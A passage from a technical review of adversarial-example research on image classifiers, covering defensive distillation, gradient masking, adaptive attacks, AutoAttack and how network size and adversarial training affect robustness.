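| T = 100 | 26.6% | 24.4% | 26.6% |

The success rate depends heavily on the temperature of the network used to make the examples, and hardly at all on the temperature of the network under attack. The network distilled at T = 100 was most vulnerable to examples made at T = 5. The figures all fit multiples of 1/90, so each probably comes from only 90 attempts, but the drop from 78.8% to 26.6% in the last column is too large to be chance. As in the temperature experiment on MNIST, a high temperature makes adversarial examples harder to find, but gives little protection against examples found on another network.

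## 2017 onwards: the revised defence, gradient masking and how defences are tested

Defensive distillation barely changed where adversarial examples lie, but it hid the gradients that attackers used to find them. Papernot and his collaborators named this effect gradient masking in their 2016 work on substitute models. A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

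Goodfellow and Papernot explain the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose a classifier outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the image shifts these percentages slightly, and an attacker can use the gradient to find changes that make "cat" more likely. The defender then makes the classifier return only the label "airplane". A tiny change no longer affects the output, so the gradient is zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. But the classifier still assigns every image the same label as before, so it makes the same mistakes, and an attacker can find many of them with a substitute network.

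Gradient masking gives false assurance because an attack whose search is misdirected has the same low success rate as an attack on a robust network. Goodfellow and Papernot found that early adversarial training also masked gradients to some extent. Networks trained on one-step examples usually resisted new one-step examples, but slower, multi-step attacks usually fooled them.

### The revised defence

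In 2017, Papernot and McDaniel proposed a version of defensive distillation meant to withstand attacks that use substitute models or optimisation. It still trains two networks in turn, but both stay at temperature T = 1 throughout (although a figure caption allows a higher temperature for the second). The temperature doesn't drop after training, so the mismatch that saturated the original network's softmax doesn't arise.

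The second network now learns how uncertain the first one was about each image. To measure this, the method uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in a network. Designers normally use dropout only during training, to reduce overfitting. The revised procedure has four steps:

1. Train the first network on hard labels.
2. Leave dropout on, run each training image through this network 20 times and record the logits. The results differ because each run switches off different units.
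3. Measure how much the logits vary between runs, and turn this into a new label.
4. Train the second network on the new labels. It has one extra output, an "outlier" class for suspicious inputs.

The uncertainty of image x is the variance of its logits over the N = 20 runs, added up over the classes:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\sum_{j}\big(z_j^{m}(x) - \bar z_j(x)\big)^2$$

Here z_j^m is the logit for class j in run m, and z̄_j is its average over the runs. The new label divides all the probability between the correct class and the outlier class:

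$$k_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{correct}} = 1 - \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}},$$

where σ_max is the highest uncertainty of any training image. Papernot and McDaniel set α to 0.9, which gives these labels:

| Uncertainty as a share of the maximum | Correct class | Outlier class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
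| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If an image's uncertainty is above about 56% of the maximum, its label gives more weight to "outlier" than to its real class. A single image sets the maximum, so one extremely ambiguous digit in the training data would lower the outlier weight in every other image's label.

These labels give every wrong digit a probability of zero, so they leave out information such as a particular 7's resemblance to a 1. The inventors originally credited this kind of information for the defence's success.

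Papernot and McDaniel also add a penalty to the training loss, intended to protect against very small changes:

$$-\gamma \cdot \max\Big(\max_{j \neq \text{correct, outlier}} z_j - z_{\text{correct}},\; 40\Big)$$

The signs in the penalty term are probably misprinted. As printed, the term stays constant unless a wrong digit's logit is more than 40 above the correct one, and beyond that point it rewards a larger error. Presumably the penalty should push the correct logit up to 40 above those of the wrong digits. That would widen the gaps between logits, as high-temperature training did, but a gap of 40 is too small for the wrong digits' probabilities to round to zero.

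### Results on MNIST

The revised network classified 97.28% of clean MNIST digits correctly and put fewer than 1% in the outlier class. An undefended network of the same design classified 98.41% correctly.

Papernot and McDaniel counted an attack as stopped if the network classified the altered image as its original digit or as an outlier. In their tests, the fast gradient method fooled the undefended network 90.8% of the time, JSMA 92.2%, and an optimisation attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner 96.0%. The revised network correctly classified or flagged as outliers a large fraction of the fast gradient and JSMA examples when the L2 size of the change was below 4. Above about 5, the changes began to alter the digit itself, for example by partly erasing it.

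The optimisation attack still succeeded when its confidence parameter κ was between 2 and 2.5. This range is narrow, but an attacker can try several values of κ. The test with this attack is also the most informative of the three, because the original defence had already stopped the other two attacks.

To check for gradient masking, Papernot and McDaniel made adversarial examples on other networks with the same architecture and training data, some with the revised defence and some with no defence. The transferred examples fooled the revised network about as often as direct attacks did. The original defence had failed this kind of test, so the revised version probably masks gradients less. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary, and it covered only MNIST.

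The outlier class also creates a new way for an attack to fail. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct digit, and the easiest way to do that may be to push the image into the outlier class, where the defence catches it. An attacker who knows about the outlier class would avoid it. Pintor and colleagues found this problem in a different defence, where the original attack sometimes got stuck in the rejection class. After they ran the attack for longer and made it avoid that class, robust accuracy fell from 75% to 3%.

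### Adaptive attacks and the ten detectors

Nobody seems to have published an independent adaptive attack, meaning one designed around the defence, on the complete revised method. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested similar versions of the method's two main ingredients in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a study of ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

One method trains a network to put adversarial examples into an extra class. It detected 98.5% of examples made on an undefended network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 change to the images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. The revised distillation instead trains its outlier class on clean images that the network is uncertain about, rather than on adversarial examples.

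Another method leaves dropout on after training. It runs each input through the network 30 times and rejects it if the answers vary too much. On MNIST it detected 75% of examples from an attacker who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack treated the uncertainty score as an additional class, and the method still detected 60% of the examples. They traced this to the score's use of probabilities instead of logits, which made the search work poorly. They then fixed several random dropout patterns, treated each as a separate network, and searched for one image that would fool them all. This succeeded 98% of the time.

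Dropout still made attacks harder. The average change needed to fool the network on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to the size people notice. On CIFAR-10 it grew about fivefold but remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten methods they hadn't completely broken. However, its benefit came from randomness while the network was in use. Papernot and McDaniel use dropout to produce training labels and describe no randomness in the finished network, so their defence may not share the benefit.

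Against an attacker who knew about the detector, five of the ten methods gave no extra robustness, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple datasets. One apparent success depended on a peculiarity of MNIST. The pixels around the edges of its images are almost always pure black, and ordinary attacks brighten them slightly. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, detected this difference on MNIST but found nothing on CIFAR-10. This is a reason for caution about defences that have worked only on MNIST, such as the revised distillation.

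Carlini and Wagner recommended that defenders use strong attacks with many steps, attack the defence with full knowledge of it, test on more than MNIST, report how many clean inputs a detector rejects, and release their code. They found no public code for seven of the ten methods, even after contacting the inventors.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018. All nine claimed to resist white-box attacks, and none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially. (Later summaries sometimes get this wrong. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) gives the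 number as all seven.)

They describe three types of obfuscated gradient and a way round each:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step with no useful slope or with numerical errors. The attacker runs the defence normally to get its answer but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence uses randomness. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
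- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that repeatedly cleans up the image before classifying it. The attacker rewrites the search in terms of other variables, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the long computation.

One defence compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. The compression rounds away small changes and has no useful gradient. Pintor and colleagues attacked a version of this defence using smooth approximations of the compression and of another masking layer, and aimed for confident mistakes. Robust accuracy fell from 74% to about 1%. They class both this defence and the rounding errors in defensive distillation as examples of shattered gradients.

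Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that a defence is masking gradients:

1. One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
2. Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
4. Random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.
5. Allowing a larger change doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

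Each result would be very odd if the gradient attack were working properly, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and an attacker with no limit on the size of the change could replace the image with one from another class. Defensive distillation showed the second sign when examples from a substitute network fooled it after a direct attack had failed, and the third in Pintor and colleagues' test without a limit. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may miss some cases of masking, so a defence that shows none of the signs could still be weak.

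The two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. One, by Aleksander Mądry and collaborators, kept a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 when each colour value could change by at most 0.031. Of the seven that relied on obfuscated gradients, five were tested on CIFAR-10 or the larger ImageNet dataset and kept 5% or less without added adversarial training, and another kept 9%. The partially broken defence, for MNIST, kept 55%.

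### Checklists and the need for adaptive attacks

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues drew on experience of failed evaluations to publish a checklist for testing defences. They made it a living document because they expected the common mistakes to change. They described its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good evaluation and warned that following it blindly would probably do harm.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the defences' inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy worked against all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be carefully tuned to each defence.

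### AutoAttack

An automatic test can still catch many errors with little effort. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Most researchers were then testing defences with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the image back within the permitted limit after each one. Croce and Hein identified a badly chosen step size and the cross-entropy loss as two common reasons why PGD fails.

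Their version, Auto-PGD, sets its own step size. It begins with a step of twice the limit ε, which lets it explore widely. At checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss or if progress has stalled. After halving the step, it continues from the best image found so far.

To replace cross-entropy, they proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

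The top of the fraction is the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit, and the bottom is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same number scales both gaps by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. For example, logits of 4, 0 and −1 give −4/5 = −0.8, and logits of 400, 0 and −100 give −400/500, which is also −0.8. The scaling that made distillation's gradients vanish therefore has no effect on DLR. The Carlini–Wagner objective grows with the logits, so extreme scaling could in principle cause problems for it.

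The four attacks in AutoAttack are:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- The fast adaptive boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that works.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, because the result of a single attack can be badly misleading. One CIFAR-10 model had a published robust accuracy of 31.4%. Auto-PGD left its accuracy at 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss but reduced it to zero with the DLR loss.

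Pintor and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran Auto-PGD on a distilled MNIST network. Robust accuracy was 99% with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the DLR loss. This suggests that AutoAttack would have exposed the original defence without anyone first working out why other attacks failed.

Croce and Hein tested over 50 models from 35 papers. Among the 49 without a random component, robust accuracy was lower than published in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test.

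It is less effective against unusual defences. Pintor and colleagues attacked one that deliberately makes the network's output jagged, so that nearby images have very different gradients. Robust accuracy was 67% in the original evaluation, 35% and 28% under the two forms of Auto-PGD, and 9% under an attack that averaged the gradient over 2,000 nearby points.

AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public ranking of defences that covered more than 120 models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), public rankings excluded defences that were hard to evaluate, such as those with randomness or steps without a gradient. Excluding them makes the scores easier to compare, but testing those defences still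 requires adaptive attacks designed for each one.

### Finding out why an attack failed

In their first note on distillation, Carlini and Wagner had advised researchers to find out why an attack fails. Pintor and colleagues turned this advice into six automatic checks, which they call indicators of attack failure:

| What the check finds | Usual remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or produces an error | Replace the faulty step with a smooth approximation |
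| The loss jumps around between almost identical images | Average the gradient over many nearby images or runs |
| The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different image | Correct the software |
| The loss was still improving when the attack stopped | Use more steps or larger ones |
| The examples fool a simplified copy of the model but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
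| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Choose a different loss |

The first and last checks flagged a problem on the distilled network. The third detected a bug that Pintor and colleagues found in four widely used attack libraries. The libraries returned the last image that PGD reached, even if that image failed to fool the model and an earlier one had succeeded. This bug could make a defence look more robust than it was.

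Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six recent models that had performed well in published tests. For every model, the attack without a limit failed on at least two of ten images. Their published robustness may therefore be too high, but the check doesn't show by how much. Passing all six checks doesn't prove that a model is robust, since the checks cover only known kinds of failure.

Published defences have continued to fail under stronger attacks, including defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attack success rates mostly above 90% against language-model defences whose original papers reported rates near zero. For image classifiers and systems that combine images with text, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no defence yet satisfactorily combines practical robustness, guarantees and the ability to scale to large models.

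### Continued use of distillation and high temperatures

Defensive distillation still appears in surveys as a standard defence. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) lists it with adversarial training among the common ways to strengthen a model, but also describes the substitute-model attack that defeats it. The tutorial repeats the inventors' findings on the revised version and cites no independent test of it.

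They also report an earlier study that tried distillation on text classifiers and found little or no improvement. The study's explanation was that attacks on text use the gradient only to find the most important words and don't add it to the input. That explanation is incomplete, because a gradient that has rounded to zero can't be used to rank words either. But the negative result didn't depend on an adaptive attack, since ordinary attacks already worked.

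In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness Through Model Optimization on Clean Data*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, Yang (2024) also proposes training with a raised softmax temperature, but without the second network, to protect against untargeted attacks. Yang reports better resistance to these attacks and to ordinary image corruption, with no significant loss of accuracy. Yang suggests that a higher temperature makes the network learn more evenly from easy and difficult images.

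The improvement against attacks is doubtful. Katzir and Elovici trained a similar network, and it resisted untargeted attacks because its gradients vanished. Yang notes that temperature affects both how the model learns and how attacks generate adversarial examples, which fits this explanation. Yang's summary of the results mentions no attack adapted to the raised temperature. Repeating the attacks with the DLR loss, or with the logits divided by the training temperature, would show how much of the improvement is real. The improvement on corrupted images is harder to explain by gradient masking, because ordinary corruption doesn't use gradients.

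Yang's second method uses distillation. A teacher network learns from shrunken images, and a student that sees the full-sized images learns partly from the teacher. The method is based on the idea that a network with fewer inputs is harder to fool, as the linear explanation of adversarial examples would predict. Carlini and Wagner's study of detectors included a related defence, which reduced each MNIST image to its 25 most important components. This made a simple fully connected network nearly three times as hard to fool, but still easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network (the usual type for images). The same reduction gave a convolutional network no benefit.

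## 2017–2026: measurements of model size and robustness

Gradient masking can distort a comparison of network sizes. If large networks give attackers less useful gradients than small ones do, they will look more robust than they are. The training method also matters, because extra capacity could improve robustness under adversarial training but not under ordinary training on clean images, or the reverse.

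### Ordinary training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues are best known for their work on adversarial training, but in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) they also varied the size of networks trained only on clean images. The larger networks resisted the fast gradient sign method better, especially when it could change each pixel only slightly. The result doesn't show whether the larger networks had fewer adversarial examples near the clean images or were just harder to fool in a single step.

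*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that networks with more capacity resisted attacks that follow the gradient of the loss, but were more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack. It presents this as evidence that larger networks have smaller gradients, and concludes that capacity doesn't bring "real robustness". Softmax saturation, as in defensive distillation, would produce the same pattern.

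Chen and colleagues suspected that failed attacks might explain why published results conflicted. Their 2024 review of over-parameterised networks (those with more parameters than they need to fit the training data perfectly) includes a replication of Mądry's result, but neither study checked that its attack worked. The review also includes opposing evidence, such as a finding that over-parameterisation can make a network rely more on misleading cues like an image's background.

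To test whether larger networks are easier to attack, Chen and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a fully connected network on MNIST, and a residual network on CIFAR-10. They built each design in ten widths and kept the training data, training settings and attacks the same for all ten. They attacked every network with PGD and then with AutoAttack, limiting the L2 size of the change to each input. They also ran the six checks for attack failure that Pintor's group had developed, which found no problems.

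In all three designs, the larger networks made clearly fewer errors under attack. Extra width kept improving robustness after it stopped improving accuracy on clean images. The claim that larger networks are easier to fool is therefore wrong for these networks, and attack failure is unlikely to explain their lower error rates.

The experiment is small, however. The researchers trained on 3,000 MNIST images and 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested on 1,000 of each, so sampling error could shift an error rate by up to about three percentage points. On CIFAR-10 they allowed a change of at most 0.30 in L2, well below the usual 0.5. Their PGD attack may also have been too weak at the largest limit on MNIST, which was 3.0. By their formula, each of the attack's 100 steps changes a pixel by 0.001, so the attack can move an image by at most 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. AutoAttack, which sets its own step sizes,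 showed the same trend and is better evidence.

A larger network may still be easy to fool, even if it is harder to fool than a smaller one. Mądry and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network correctly classified 99.2% of clean digits, but only 6.4% after the fast gradient sign method changed pixels by up to 0.3.

### Parameter count and effective dimensionality

In *Complexity Matters*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2024) compared ready-made image classifiers from several families, including ResNet, VGG, MobileNet and YOLO. Within a family, the larger models tended to lose less accuracy under attack, although the difference was sometimes marginal and some families didn't show it. Across families, size had little correlation with robustness.

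They suggest measuring complexity by effective dimensionality instead, which roughly counts the parameters that the data has pinned down:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}$$

Each λ_i is the curvature of the loss along one direction in parameter space, and z is a positive constant. A direction with strong curvature adds nearly 1 to the total, and a flat direction adds nearly 0. With z = 1, a three-parameter model with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 has an effective dimensionality of 0.99 + 0.50 + 0.01 = 1.5.

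In most of the families, the larger models had lower effective dimensionality, and models with lower effective dimensionality were generally more robust. Adversarial training also lowered effective dimensionality. A network with more parameters may learn a simpler function, so the intuition that complicated functions are fragile could be right even though the capacity claim is wrong. This evidence is only correlational, and ResNet on ImageNet and VGG on the CIFAR datasets didn't follow the trend between size and effective dimensionality.

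### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training changes what the network learns from. Mądry and colleagues wrote its goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the change δ, within the limit ε, that raises the loss most. The defender chooses the parameters θ that minimize the average of this worst-case loss, which is the outer minimization. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no permitted change can make the network misclassify it.

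Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training procedure approximates it with PGD:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the limit to each one.
2. Run several steps of PGD against the current network to raise the loss.
3. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the resulting adversarial examples.
4. Repeat with the next batch, making new adversarial examples against the updated network.

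On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of 2/255 each, within a limit of 8/255. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), the usual ten steps make training take about nine times as much computation.

The method could fail if PGD often missed the worst changes, so Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different adversarial examples, but their losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that other gradient attacks are unlikely to find much worse examples, although it can't rule out rare ones that gradient attacks would miss.

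### The capacity experiment

Mądry and colleagues expected adversarial training to need a larger network than ordinary training. An ordinary network has to separate the training images, which can be treated as points, while a robust network has to separate small boxes around those points, each containing every image within the perturbation limit. A straight line that separates the points may cut through some of the boxes, so separating the boxes may require a more complicated boundary.

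To test this on MNIST, they began with a tiny convolutional network that had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and a hidden layer of 64 units. They then kept doubling its size. For CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. They trained one copy of each network on clean images, another on fast-gradient-sign examples and a third on PGD examples.

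The small MNIST networks learned to classify clean digits, but when trained against PGD with a limit of 0.3, they ended up giving the same answer for every image. The loss function helps explain why. If a small network is accurate on clean digits but an attacker can reduce the correct digit's probability to 1%, its worst-case loss is −ln 0.01 = 4.6. A network that ignores the image and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of −ln 0.1 = 2.3, which no attacker can raise. Training will therefore favour this constant output unless the network has enough capacity to get its loss under attack below 2.3.

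As capacity grew, the loss on PGD examples fell. Larger networks were also less vulnerable to examples transferred from other networks, and their gradients were less correlated with those of the source networks. Networks trained on fast-gradient-sign examples with a large perturbation limit overfitted to these one-step examples and had no robustness against PGD, even with more capacity.

The best MNIST network had 32 and 64 filters and a hidden layer of 1,024 units. It still classified 89.3% of digits correctly under the strongest PGD attack, which used 100 steps and 20 random restarts. The wide CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of attacked ones.

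The experiment holds the data, attack and training method fixed, so it is good evidence that adversarial training needs capacity. It does not support the idea that shrinking a network protects it. It also cannot show that more capacity always helps, because the smallest networks were extremely small and the CIFAR-10 comparison included only two sizes.

### The case for small networks

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) disputes Mądry and colleagues' advice to increase capacity. It points out that the MNIST networks Mądry's group trained leave much of their capacity unused, and calls extra capacity "a liability in terms of robustness".

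Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, backed this view with a four-layer CIFAR-10 network with 184,800 parameters. They compared it with Mądry and colleagues' network, which has about 250 times as many. The small network used strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It was also adversarially trained with the same PGD settings as the large one, so it isn't an example of a naturally robust small network.

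The large network was more accurate under PGD until the limit reached about 40/255, five times the customary value, and the small one was more accurate beyond that. The researchers also tried swapping randomly chosen pixels, and there the small network did better at much lower levels of damage. With 26% of the pixels swapped, it classified 63.1% of images correctly and the large network 31.7%. Because the swaps were random, this tests resistance to corruption more than to attack.

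The test of the saliency-map attack, JSMA, on ten source images probably overstates the small network's advantage. When the attack could change 1% of an image's colour values, it succeeded 20% of the time on the small network and 33% on the large one. With 100 images, the rates were nearly equal, at 26.9% and 28.4%.

The two networks also differ in depth, regularisation and other training details, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Galloway and colleagues' comparison of the small network with and without weight decay is more informative because it keeps the size fixed. For PGD limits below 16/255, weight decay usually raised accuracy by three to six percentage points.

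They found a larger effect in the logistic regression that tells 3s from 7s, which Goodfellow's group had fooled 99% of the time with pixel changes of 0.25. With weight decay and a better starting point, the error rate under the same attack fell to 59%, while errors on clean digits rose from 1.6% to about 4%. As in Karpathy's experiment with linear classifiers, constraining the weights helped without reducing their number.

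Adversarial training on fast-gradient-sign examples also worked on this tiny model, which then correctly classified about 71% of attacked digits and 96% of clean ones. Small models can therefore gain some robustness from adversarial training if the task is simple enough, such as telling two digits apart instead of ten. But the gain was narrow, because brightening a few well-chosen pixels still defeated the model.

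Shen (2024), in *The investigation of robustness differences for variously-sized models in adversarial attacks*, also favours small models. Shen adversarially trained four image classifiers, found that the larger ones were less robust afterwards, and recommended smaller models for practical use, with distillation to improve their accuracy. But the four models (VGG16, ResNet18, GoogLeNet and a vision transformer) have very different designs. Since size predicts little about robustness across model families, this result is weak evidence about the effect of size.

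### Wider networks need a different training setting

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) challenge the advice to increase capacity more seriously in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the network classifies the clean version correctly and no permitted change alters its answer. They measure these two conditions separately, and call the share of images that meet the second "perturbation stability", whether or not the answer is correct.

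Many versions of adversarial training have a corresponding split in their loss:

$$\text{loss on clean images} + \lambda \cdot (\text{extra loss an attacker can cause})$$

A higher λ puts more weight on stability. Researchers often chose λ on a small network and reused it for a large one, because adversarial training is slow.

Wu and colleagues trained a 34-layer network for CIFAR-10 at three widths, with several values of λ, and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. They repeated each experiment three times. These are the averages for two values of λ, using a popular form of adversarial training called TRADES:

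| λ | Measure | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Clean accuracy | 76.26% | 84.44% | 84.90% |
| 6 | Perturbation stability | 69.33% | 68.27% | 67.25% |
| 6 | Robust accuracy | 47.81% | 54.45% | 54.18% |
| 18 | Clean accuracy | 70.13% | 79.97% | 82.21% |
| 18 | Perturbation stability | 74.63% | 73.77% | 72.04% |
| 18 | Robust accuracy | 47.02% | 55.43% | 56.43% |

At λ = 6, the value in common use, doubling the width from 5 to 10 did not improve robust accuracy. The narrower network scored 0.27 points higher, which is within the variation between runs. At λ = 18, the widest network was the most robust. The best λ was 9 for width 1, 12 for width 5 and 18 for width 10. At these settings, robust accuracy rose with width, from 48.01% to 55.61% and then 56.43%.

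Stability fell as width increased at every value of λ, which Wu and colleagues take to mean that wider models are more vulnerable. But a network that gives every image the same label, as the small networks in Mądry and colleagues' experiment did, is perfectly stable without being useful. Subtracting robust accuracy from stability gives the share of images to which a network gives the same wrong label with and without the attack. At λ = 6 this share is 21.5% for the narrowest network and 13.1% for the widest, so the narrowest network's advantage in stability comes entirely from its wrong answers.

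Wu and colleagues also measured how steeply the loss changes with the image, and found that it changes more steeply in wider networks. They offer a mathematical explanation for this, but the widest network still had the best robust accuracy once λ was high enough.

Searching for the best λ took 192 GPU hours for the widest network. Wu and colleagues found a faster method that reached the same robustness in 50 GPU hours. It adjusts λ during training to keep the two parts of the loss in the same ratio as in a well-tuned small network. They also used it to train a 28-layer network with extra unlabelled data at two widths. With the same data, attack and training method, and λ adapted to each network, the larger network was modestly more robust. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.84% at width 20, compared with 60.02% for the network at width 10.

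### Where the extra capacity goes

Widening a whole network hides the possibility that capacity helps in some layers and hurts in others. In 2021, Huang, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on a standard 34-layer network, which processes an image in three stages of five blocks each. They gave each stage one, three, five, seven or nine blocks, which makes 125 combinations, and trained all of them adversarially on CIFAR-10 with the same settings. They then reduced the width of each stage in turn. The table gives robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD:

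| Network | Parameters | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks 5-5-5 (standard) | 46.16 million | 51.43% |
| Blocks 9-7-1 | 22.19 million | 54.03% |
| Widths 10-10-10 (standard) | 46.16 million | 52.04% |
| Widths 10-10-4 | 17.05 million | 54.28% |
| Widths 10-10-2 | 12.66 million | 53.95% |

Reducing the last stage made the network more robust, but removing blocks from the first two stages made it less robust. The standard network ranked only 45th of the 125. Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust than others with more than 80 million, and among those with about 20 million, robust accuracy varied by around six percentage points depending on where the blocks were.

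The same standard network appears twice in the table with slightly different results, presumably from separate training runs, so differences of about half a point may mean little. Picking the best of 125 networks by their scores on the test images also inflates the winner's score. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage, and this overall pattern is more reliable than any single score.

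The last stage contains most of the parameters. Narrowing it from 10 to 4 removes 29 million of the network's 46 million parameters, so a parameter count mostly measures the part of the network where extra capacity helps least. Huang and colleagues suggest that the last stage has the most direct effect on how sharply the output changes, because it is closest to the output. But removing it made robustness two points lower than the standard network's, so some capacity is necessary there.

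Once they had found a better shape, making the network larger helped again. They scaled all three stages of the 10-10-4 design together:

| Scale | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 0.5 | 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 1 | 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 1.5 | 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 2 | 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

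The gains shrink quickly as models grow. Going from 1 million to 4 million parameters added over three points of robust accuracy, while going from 17 million to 68 million added less than half a point. A well-shaped network with 4 million parameters was more robust than the standard one with 46 million.

The new shape's advantage shrinks under a stronger attack. Huang and colleagues compared their largest network with a standard one of similar size, about 67 million parameters. With ordinary PGD training, the new shape improved accuracy by 2.3 percentage points under PGD but only 0.9 under AutoAttack, from 49.18% to 50.03%. With TRADES training, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.83% to 53.46%.

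Huang and colleagues trained every reduced network from scratch, so their results show that a smaller design can be more robust, but not that compressing a trained network makes it more robust. Pruning, which deletes weights or whole filters after training, is a separate intervention, and in one simple case it can't affect robustness. When Galloway and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their small network, adversarial training and weight decay left many filters unused. Deleting a filter whose weights are all zero reduces the parameter count but doesn't change the network's outputs, so every adversarial example still works. Pruning can change robustness only by removing weights that affect the outputs, and the network may need those weights to be robust.

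### Scaling up data, compute and size

Later experiments used far more training images. According to the summary of image-classifier research in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), extra unlabelled data, depth and width all improve robustness, but scale alone isn't a full solution.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, ranging from 36 million to 266 million parameters, with different losses, numbers of attack steps and amounts of data. Without synthetic images, the choice of loss and other training details had a large effect on robustness. With a million synthetic images added, those choices mattered less and size mattered more. This fits the idea that a large network needs enough data to use its capacity.

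They also took the best AutoAttack result at each level of training compute and fitted a power law:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{compute})^{0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much compute multiplies robust accuracy by only 10^0.01, or about 1.023. A network with 60% robust accuracy would reach about 61.4%. Compute here includes longer training and more attack steps as well as larger networks, so the formula doesn't isolate the effect of size.

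Bartoldson and colleagues separated size from data. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, and used a common method of adversarial training throughout. When the synthetic images were of the highest quality, they modelled the loss as

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are positive constants fitted to the results. The first term falls as the network grows, the second falls as the data grows, and E is a loss that neither can remove. This formula can't represent a network that becomes less robust because it is too large, so the choice of formula rules out part of the capacity claim in advance. It did, however, predict the results of training runs that the researchers hadn't used to fit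 it.

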